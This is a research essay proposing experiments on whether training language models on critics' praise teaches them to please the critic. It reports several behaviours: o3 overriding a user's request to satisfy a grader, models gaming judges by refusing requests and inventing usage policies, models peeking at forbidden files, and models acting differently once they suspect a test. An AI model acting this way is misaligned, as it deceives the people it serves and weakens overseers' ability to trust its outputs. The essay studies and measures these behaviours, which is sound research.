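The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the gpt-oss-120b result suggests that learning to cheat made the model more responsive to graders in general. The original model's 33 points show that a fairly ordinary model can lean towards the grader without being trained to cheat.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so it is hard to tell whether a failure to find reward-seeking is due to the model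 or the documents.

The positive results have other limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method compares only the authorities the researchers chose, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does. Training on documents also produces a new model, which might differ from the original in more than its beliefs. A bias in the documents towards one authority could distort any single gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

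### Reasoning about the grader that the model doesn't write down

Some models mention their graders openly. Højmark and colleagues picked out a striking example from a late o3 checkpoint. The user asks for an odd number, but other data in the prompt shows that a grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to ignore the user and satisfy the grader. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Counting only the transcripts that mention the grader would have missed some of the behaviour.

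They also cite evidence from inside Anthropic's models. In about 5% of episodes sampled during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's findings alone, because it suggests that the model used the representation to earn some of its reward.

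Marks and colleagues found something similar in their deliberately built model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into simpler parts called features. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time at the point where the model begins its answer, and two of these concerned errors in reward models. So the model seems to have represented its critic's tastes even when no question mentioned them. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and would have found these features harder to recognise in an unfamiliar model.

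### Why varied training may favour critic-following

A model can earn a high reward on a task by learning a trick specific to that task. With 10,000 attempts at one task, it has plenty of chances to find such a trick. If the same 10,000 attempts are spread over 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten at each, which may be too few to learn a separate trick for every task. But the model can still use all 10,000 attempts to practice a strategy that works on every task, such as finding out how the answer will be scored.

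Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and works through the argument in a toy model. On every task, the model either reasons about the reward or uses task-specific skills. Each approach improves with use, and practice on one task also helps on similar ones. With only one task, reasoning about the reward comes to dominate if it starts with an advantage or improves much faster. As the number of tasks grows, it can dominate even if it was very rare at first.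 The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be, and the relation is nearly linear on a log-log plot.

This result depends on two assumptions: that reasoning about the reward gives an average advantage, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. One reader of the essay objected that if reasoning about the reward only helps a model that already has the specific skills, it may do better to keep improving those skills. Another point from the same discussion is that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks but is not usually considered reward-seeking.

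Varied training should therefore mainly weaken taste-following, which consists of separate habits. It could favour task-following as well as critic-following, because both are general strategies. A model gains little by reasoning about the critic instead of the task if the critic never praises wrong answers, but critic-following earns more praise if the critic often does, as many critics in earlier studies did.

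The starting model matters too, because a trait that none of a model's actions show can't spread, as Soubki and colleagues note. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads in one common form of reinforcement learning. In each batch, the gain in the behaviour's log-weight is

constant × share of attempts that show it × their average advantage in reward

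With the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts is therefore reinforced 20 times as much per batch as one that appears in 1%. A model that already reasons about graders fairly often could come to rely on that reasoning much sooner than one that rarely does.

### Does naming the verdict encourage critic-following?

None of these studies tested a model conditioned on praise. The o3 checkpoints came from reinforcement learning, and the model that Marks and colleagues studied saw no critique in its prompt. Conditioning on praise differs from both in ways that could make a model more or less likely to follow the critic.

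Conditioning on praise might lead models to aim at the critic more than ordinary reinforcement learning does, partly because the model's input always includes the critic's verdict. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is never in the input, and the model can score well without representing a grader. A model trained on critiques has to use them to predict the answers, and to do this perfectly it must reproduce how the critic reacts, including the critic's mistakes.

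Reproducing a critic's past reactions is still different from tracking its current preferences. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, every critique came from the same critic with the same instructions. Their model could learn that "rigorous" goes with numbered steps without learning who uses the word or why. If the model were then told in the prompt that the critic had come to dislike numbered steps, nothing in this training would have taught it to stop writing them.

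Training on many critics could teach a model to aim at whichever critic it is given. Suppose that 50 people with different tastes write the critiques, and that each prompt includes some information about the person. The model could memorise a separate set of phrases for each person, or it could learn the general skill of working out what a person likes from a description. Training favours the general skill more as the number of critics grows, just as it favours general strategies more as the number of tasks grows. Feedback from real users, which Luo and colleagues hope to use, would come from thousands of critics. Training on it would make the model more useful to people who want different things, but also better at telling each of them what they want to hear.

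The main reason to expect less critic-following is that conditioning applies less pressure than a long reinforcement learning run. In the first stage of Luo and colleagues' method, a base model wrote the answers with no information that a critic would read them. The answers have features that the critic happened to favor, but they probably contain little text written deliberately to please it, whereas Marks and colleagues' training data was full of such text.

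Repeated rounds of conditioning could change this, as they did with the taste for concision. Suppose 2% of a model's answers come from reasoning about the critic, and the critic praises these 1.5 times as often as the others. With exact conditioning, their share rises to 3% after one round and 54% after ten. The second stage of Luo and colleagues' method repeats conditioning like this.

Using supervised training does not by itself prevent a model from learning to aim at the critic. It accounted for over half of the increase in held-out behaviours in Marks and colleagues' experiment. Højmark and colleagues used only supervised training to make their grader-pleasing model. They instructed a model to serve the grader, kept the attempts that matched the grader's stated preference, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader looked like the model's own goal. In both cases, the researchers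 chose examples of the behaviour they wanted. A critic could accidentally select similar examples, but only if some of the answers were already attempts to please it.

Stating the verdict in the prompt might even help contain the problem. Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for a flawed behaviour that the reward would encourage anyway. The model can then learn the behaviour as following an instruction, which makes it less likely to spread to other prompts, though this protection is only partial. A praise condition might similarly teach a model to please the critic only when the prompt contains praise. That would protect people who use the model without a praise condition, but not those who add one to get a better answer.

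For a single round with one critic, taste-following therefore seems more likely than critic-following. Critic-following could become more likely with repeated rounds, many different critics, and a starting model that already reasons about graders. The o3 transcript about odd and even numbers is the closest of these examples to a praise condition, because the prompt revealed what would be rewarded. In that transcript, o3 followed the grader against the user's request. But o3 learned this habit through reinforcement learning, and only a belief-change test on a praise-conditioned model could show whether training on critiques produces the same habit.

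## Experiments that could tell the possibilities apart

No published study appears to have trained a model on critiques and then changed the model's information about its critic. The study proposed here would do this and run some tests that need less compute, all on questions whose answers a program can check. It needs a small base model like the one Luo and colleagues used, three artificial critics, and several training runs with each critic.

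### Questions with a hidden answer key

Each question asks whether a formula has some property for every whole number from 0 to 999. For example, n³ − n is always divisible by 6, but n² + n + 17 is not always prime, because n = 16 gives 289, which is 17 × 17. The model has to say yes or name a number for which the claim fails. A program computes the gold label by trying all 1,000 numbers. Half of the claims are true, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

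The critics never see the gold labels. Unlike Luo and colleagues, the researchers don't use them to choose training data either.

The most important error in this study is the hasty yes, an answer that a claim always holds, based on checking a few small numbers and finding no exception. The conclusion is correct for the claim about n³ − n but not for the one about n² + n + 17. A program can detect a hasty yes from its form, without being given the claim's truth value.

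### Three critics

All three critics use the same language model, which reads a question and an answer and writes "Correct" or "Incorrect". This language model should come from a different family than the model being trained. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges with different traits and found that when the judges were copies of the student model, the shared part of their scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the student's own probability of writing the output. Training with such a critic mostly reinforces what the model was already likely to write.

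The harmless feature is whether an answer labels its steps with numbers or letters. After the reference policy writes an answer, a program chooses the labels by tossing a coin, so they have no connection with whether the answer is right. The program also replaces them with dashes before the shared language model reads the answer, so its verdict can't depend on them. A second program then adds a warm remark to some of the critiques:

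| Critic | Verdict | Warm remark |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers critic | Shared verdict | 60% of answers with numbers, 40% with letters |
| Letters critic | Shared verdict | 40% of answers with numbers, 60% with letters |
| Hasty critic | Shared verdict, except that it calls 90% of hasty yeses correct | 50% of answers with either |

Some warm remarks are about presentation ("Nicely presented") and others are bare enthusiasm ("I love this one"). Remarks about presentation are equally common for right and wrong answers, but the critics express enthusiasm only for answers they call correct. Some critiques include the remark without the verdict, so the model sees each kind of praise alone. No critique mentions labels.

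The shared language model may have tastes that nobody planted. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judge models and found that all but one had a bias about response length. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. *The Silent Judge* (2025) uses a simple test for bias that adds an irrelevant cue to a response, such as a label attributing it to an expert, then measures how much the verdict changes and whether the judge's explanation mentions the cue. The researchers could run the same test for length and confidence before training anything.

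### What the three policies predict

Training follows the method of Luo and colleagues but adds the critic's name, such as "Reviewer K", to each critique, because a model can't apply news about a critic it can't identify. The name might itself encourage critic-following, so one set of runs should leave it out.

| Test | Task-following | Taste-following | Critic-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds with the hasty critic | Accuracy holds or rises, even if the praise rate doesn't | Praise rate rises and accuracy eventually falls | Same as taste-following |
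| Labels after training with the numbers or letters critic | About half numbers with either critic | More of the labels that its critic favoured | Same as taste-following |
| "Correct", "Nicely presented" or "I love this one" in the prompt | About equally accurate with all three | As accurate as the training answers that received that remark | Same as taste-following, until it learns that the critic uses the remark differently |
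| News that the hasty critic now tests every number | Counterexample before and after | Hasty yes before and after | Hasty yes before, counterexample after |
| Documents that give the critic and users opposite tastes in labels | Follows users, or doesn't change | Doesn't change | Follows the critic |

The first three tests can separate task-following from the other two policies. Only the last two can separate taste-following from critic-following.

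A model could also follow the task when it chooses an answer and the critic's taste when it chooses labels, since the labels don't affect whether the answer is right. The label tests therefore show whether a model picks up the critic's taste at all, while the test with the hasty critic shows whether it will replace a right answer with a wrong one that the critic would praise.

### Successive rounds

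The researchers can compare the model's answers with the formula for ideal conditioning. If the user asks for "Correct. Nicely presented", a model that fits its data exactly uses the favoured labels in 60% of its answers after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three.

For the hasty critic, suppose the reference policy answers false claims with a valid counterexample 40% of the time, a hasty yes 30% of the time and some other wrong answer 30% of the time. The critic calls these correct 70%, 90% and 10% of the time, respectively. Exact conditioning on "Correct" raises accuracy on false claims to 48.3% in the first round, but lowers it to 44.3% in the second and 38.5% in the third. The praise rate rises from 58% to 82% over the same rounds. A model whose accuracy stays well above these figures has learned something other than the critic's mistakes.

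As in the proof-writing example, this contrast depends on a generous critic. If the critic accepted a hasty yes only half the time, all three policies would become more accurate.

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with reinforcement learning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and used its scores to train smaller judges. They then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges, and had the large judge score the results. When a small judge gave its score without reasoning first, the trained model's reward from that judge kept rising, but its scores from the large judge eventually fell.

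Models trained with small reasoning judges earned high scores from the large judge too, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbids it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. A small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. So a new critic's approval doesn't establish that the model succeeded at the task, and the "gold-standard" judge's score is not a gold label in the sense used here. The trick also doesn't show which policy the model learned, because a model can repeat something that earned high scores without having learned who gave them or why.

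Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning affected the trained judges' agreement with the large judge on fixed outputs much less than it affected the resulting models. The proposed study should therefore remeasure each critic's errors every round, using the model's current answers.

### Does a planted taste reach the model?

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* supports the expectation that the model will learn the critic's tastes, since traits passed from judges to students through scores alone. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training with written scoring criteria, likewise warns that models inherit their judges' biases. It adds that combining several judges reduces the biases of individual judges but not those they all share.

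*QUBRIC* (2026) found less reason for concern. It trained a model with three judges that applied the same written criteria, and a fourth judge rated the resulting models about equally good. A judge with 32 billion parameters did about as well as one with 235 billion. Explicit criteria may leave a judge less room for its own tastes. But overall quality ratings could easily miss a harmless preference. Two models that differed only in how they labelled their steps would probably get the same rating, so the proposed study counts the labels directly.

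### Three kinds of praise

Luo and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the kind of praise in the prompt. They didn't report the accuracy of the training answers paired with each kind of critique, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the model copied from its training data.

In the proposed study, the researchers can calculate in advance how often a model that copies its data should be right when asked for each kind of praise. Suppose that 40% of the training answers are right, and that 75% of the answers the critic called correct are right. Remarks about presentation don't depend on correctness, so the model should be right 40% of the time when asked for "Nicely presented" and 75% of the time when asked for "Correct". "I love this one" should also give 75%, even though it doesn't mention correctness, because the critic used it only for answers it had called correct.

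A task-following model would treat any of these remarks as a sign that the user wants a good answer. It should beat 40% when asked for "Nicely presented", and it may beat 75% with the other two. A small network that can't learn the critic's verdicts well might also deviate from these figures, but it would score below 75%.

### News about the critic

In the next test, the prompt includes, before the question, a few short notices, one of which says that Reviewer K now runs a program that tries every number. A critic-following model trained with the hasty critic should then give fewer hasty yeses.

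However, the notice about K also hints that small cases may not be enough. A second version of the prompt therefore gives the same news about Reviewer M, who will not read the answer. If both notices reduce hasty yeses equally, the model is responding to the hint. If the notice about K has a much larger effect, the model is responding to its critic. The same comparison can test a new taste in labels. Marks and colleagues made a similar comparison by attributing invented tastes either to reward models or to other groups.

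For the final test, the researchers use the contrastive documents of Højmark and colleagues to teach two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about what Reviewer K and users prefer. Højmark and colleagues gave both sides the same number of documents and the same amount of text, so that neither had more influence on training. They also measured three coding habits, since a result that appeared with only one might reflect a quirk of that habit. The proposed study could add two more harmless choices, such as whether the model puts its answer first or last and whether it writes small numbers as words. The researchers would need to check that the position of the answer is a harmless choice, because a model that answers before it reasons may be less accurate.

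The researchers should run both tests after every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting surface features that go with high scores from exploiting the judge itself, which is close to the difference between taste-following and critic-following. It proposes that models move from the first to the second as optimisation pressure grows. If conditioning on praise has the same effect, labels that didn't respond to news after the first round should begin to respond in later ones.

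Further runs could train a model with 50 critics who have different tastes, putting a short description of the critic in each prompt. If variety encourages a model to follow the critic's tastes, this model should adapt better to a newly described critic than a model trained with only one critic.

### Controls

The simplest control is to ask the trained model a question with no praise condition. A model that has always seen a critique before the question may behave oddly without one, so a tenth of the training examples should have an empty critique. Luo and colleagues also suggest an empty critique as a neutral condition, but for combining critiques with rewards that a program can verify.

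Another control replaces the praise condition with the instruction "Give a correct answer" for both the trained model and the reference policy. If this instruction works as well as praise, users have no reason to condition on praise, which depends on the critic's tastes.

Training a model only on answers that the gold labels confirm shows how much the model could improve with a perfect filter. It also gives a baseline for the labels, about half of which should still be numbers because the coin tosses were independent of correctness.

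Training a second model using GRPO with the same critic would separate the effect of conditioning from the effect of the critic. Comparing the two models at equal praise rates is fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of training steps, which would favour whichever method changes the model more slowly. If both models earn praise for 75% of their answers and the conditional model gives fewer hasty yeses, conditioning has done less damage for the same amount of praise.

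The last control shuffles the critiques among different answers to the same question, so that the model learns the format but nothing about what the critic likes. If conditioning on "Correct" still improves accuracy, the gain must come from what the model had learned about the word before this training.

### How many answers and training runs

Suppose that the reference policy uses numbers half the time and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%, which is what exact conditioning on one round of praise predicts. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The usual formula for the number of independent answers in each arm is

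n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.55. The result is about 390 answers per arm. Comparing the numbers critic with the letters critic is easier, because the prediction is 60% against 40%, and about 97 answers per arm are enough.

Højmark and colleagues used about 300 outputs for many of their comparisons. With 300 independent outputs in each arm, a study has about a 70% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. Højmark and colleagues were looking for much larger differences.

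Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so they carry less information than independent ones. If the model answers each question m times and the correlation between those answers is r, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and each arm needs about 1,090 answers.

Differences between training runs matter even more. Suppose the share of numbered answers varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With only one run per arm, a difference due to the seed could then be mistaken for an effect, however many answers were collected. About six runs per arm with 400 independent answers each would give 80% power to tell 50% from 60%. To tell 40% from 60%, four runs per arm with 100 answers each would be plenty.

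The model must also sample its answers at random. Luo and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a model with only a 60% preference for numbers might use them every time.

### Other explanations for the results

If numbered steps made the model reason more carefully, adopting them would both satisfy the critic's taste and help with the task. The coin tosses rule this out in the original data, but in later rounds the model chooses its own labels. The researchers can check whether numbering helps by instructing the reference policy to use numbers for some questions and letters for others, then comparing its accuracy.

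A model that can't find a counterexample to the claim that n² + n + 17 is always prime may agree with the claim whatever its critic likes, and this can look like flattery. The main comparison should therefore use false claims that the model nearly always correctly rejects without a praise condition, for example in at least eight of ten attempts. Some claims will pass this test by luck. If the model's true success rate on a claim is 50%, it still has about a 5% chance of eight or more successes. On new attempts its accuracy would fall back to about 50% even if praise had no effect. The researchers should choose the claims with one set of attempts, then use new attempts to compare the model's accuracy with and without the praise condition.

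A model may be doing what the user asked, so a short answer isn't evidence of flattery when the prompt contains "concise". The critiques in this study never mention labels, so a model that numbers its steps can't be following a stated request. The researchers should also ask each model directly to label its steps with letters. If a model can't switch to letters even when asked, its failure to switch after new information about the critic isn't evidence about its aims.

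A feature can also be too rare to measure well. When Højmark and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5 on one set of tasks, it almost never used a certain style of error handling, and the estimates for that feature were so uncertain that they obscured the comparison. Starting with an even split between numbers and letters avoids this problem and leaves room for change in both directions.

A switch after a notice in the prompt is weaker evidence of critic-following than a switch after the contrastive documents, because only the documents guard against belief transfer.

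The model may also fail to recall the documents while it works. Højmark and colleagues changed an existing training recipe to make the new beliefs easier to recall, but recall was still low on some tasks. If labels don't change, the researchers need to know whether the model could say what Reviewer K prefers and whether it ever mentioned this in its written reasoning, because a model that can't recall the preference has had no chance to act on it.

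Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model calls a stated grader preference a trap and chooses the leadership's preference instead. In another, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and writes the code in the user's style. Either model would look less inclined to follow its critic than it might be when it doesn't suspect a test. A small base model is much less likely to suspect one, and step labels seem unlikely to make a model think its character is being tested. With a more capable model, the documents are less likely than the notices to reveal the test, but the model might still notice that someone had changed its beliefs.

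### What internal probes could add

A probe is a simple measurement of a network's internal activity, meant to detect a particular concept. It might reveal whether a model represents its critic when its text doesn't mention a critic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes probes that suit this question. The researchers recorded a model's activity at the end of the sentence "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions in which the assistant "will be graded on its correctness" or "will be graded on its style". Subtracting one pattern from another gives a direction that represents the added idea, at least roughly. The proposed study could make similar directions for "Reviewer K will check whether this answer is correct" and "Reviewer K will judge how this answer looks".

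These probes are harder to interpret under a praise condition because the prompt contains a critique, and even a model that follows the task will probably represent a critic in some way. For comparison, researchers could use a prompt that attaches the same critique to someone else's answer.

When Anthropic suppressed directions for being graded and for exploiting a judge, the model's behaviour changed mostly in presentation. On coding tasks where it could most easily exploit its graders, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. The substance of its solutions changed little. Anthropic also tried an irrelevant direction, made from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station, to check whether interference alone caused the changes.

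In the proposed study, suppressing the representation of Reviewer K should bring a critic-following model's labels back towards an even split and reduce its hasty yeses. It should have little effect on a taste-following model, whose habits don't depend on representing the critic. But a null result would be weak evidence, because the direction the researchers suppressed might not be the one that represents Reviewer K.

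Anthropic's results also give reasons for caution. Sparse autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues had used to find features about reward models, failed to detect awareness of graders. Three measures of a related concept, awareness of being evaluated, correlated only weakly with one another. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common but awareness of graders fell only modestly, so something else must also have influenced the habits.

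Training can make a probe out of date by changing how the network represents a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) checks for this by running the same outputs from the original model through versions saved every ten updates, then comparing the original probe with a newly fitted one. The proposed study should repeat this check after each round.

The same paper uses an internal direction as part of the reward. Its model solves number puzzles and is told not to read a second file that contains the target number. Penalising activity along the direction nearly stopped the peeking within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles without cheating. The trained models also peeked in at most 0.4% of chess puzzles, which they had never practised. Removing the forbidden attempts from training didn't reliably prevent the cheating,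 so deleting falsely praised answers from a conditional model's data might not be enough either. But a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, so the proposed study should use its probes only for measurement.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then builds a detector from the internal activity of both. The detector could learn to tell the two versions apart instead of recognising the hacking. The proposed study could avoid this by comparing hasty yeses with counterexamples from the same trained model.

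### Results that would count against each policy

The clearest evidence against task-following would be if the model hastily said yes more often to false claims that it gets right without a praise condition. This increase should appear when the model is conditioned on praise from the hasty critic, but not on praise from either of the other two critics. A preference for including numbers wouldn't count against task-following in the choice of answers, because numbers don't make an answer worse.

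Taste-following would be less plausible if news about Reviewer K changed the model's labels or reduced its hasty yeses, while the same news about Reviewer M had neither effect. The change would have to appear without further training on critiques, because that training could give the model a new habit. An even split of labels after training with either critic would also count against taste-following, if the training was strong enough to raise the praise rate in other ways.

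A model that follows the critic should switch labels when the critic's taste changes. If a model can recall the new taste and use either kind of label when asked, but still keeps its old labels, it isn't following the critic in this setting. The result would be stronger if a second model, trained to please Reviewer K, did switch in the same test, because that would show that the test can detect critic-following.

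The model may also switch only partly. If its use of numbers falls from 77% to 60% after it learns that Reviewer K prefers letters, both a habit and a belief about the critic are probably influencing its choices. The researchers should then report how much of the preference changed and how much remained for each kind of question, rather than assign the whole model to one policy.
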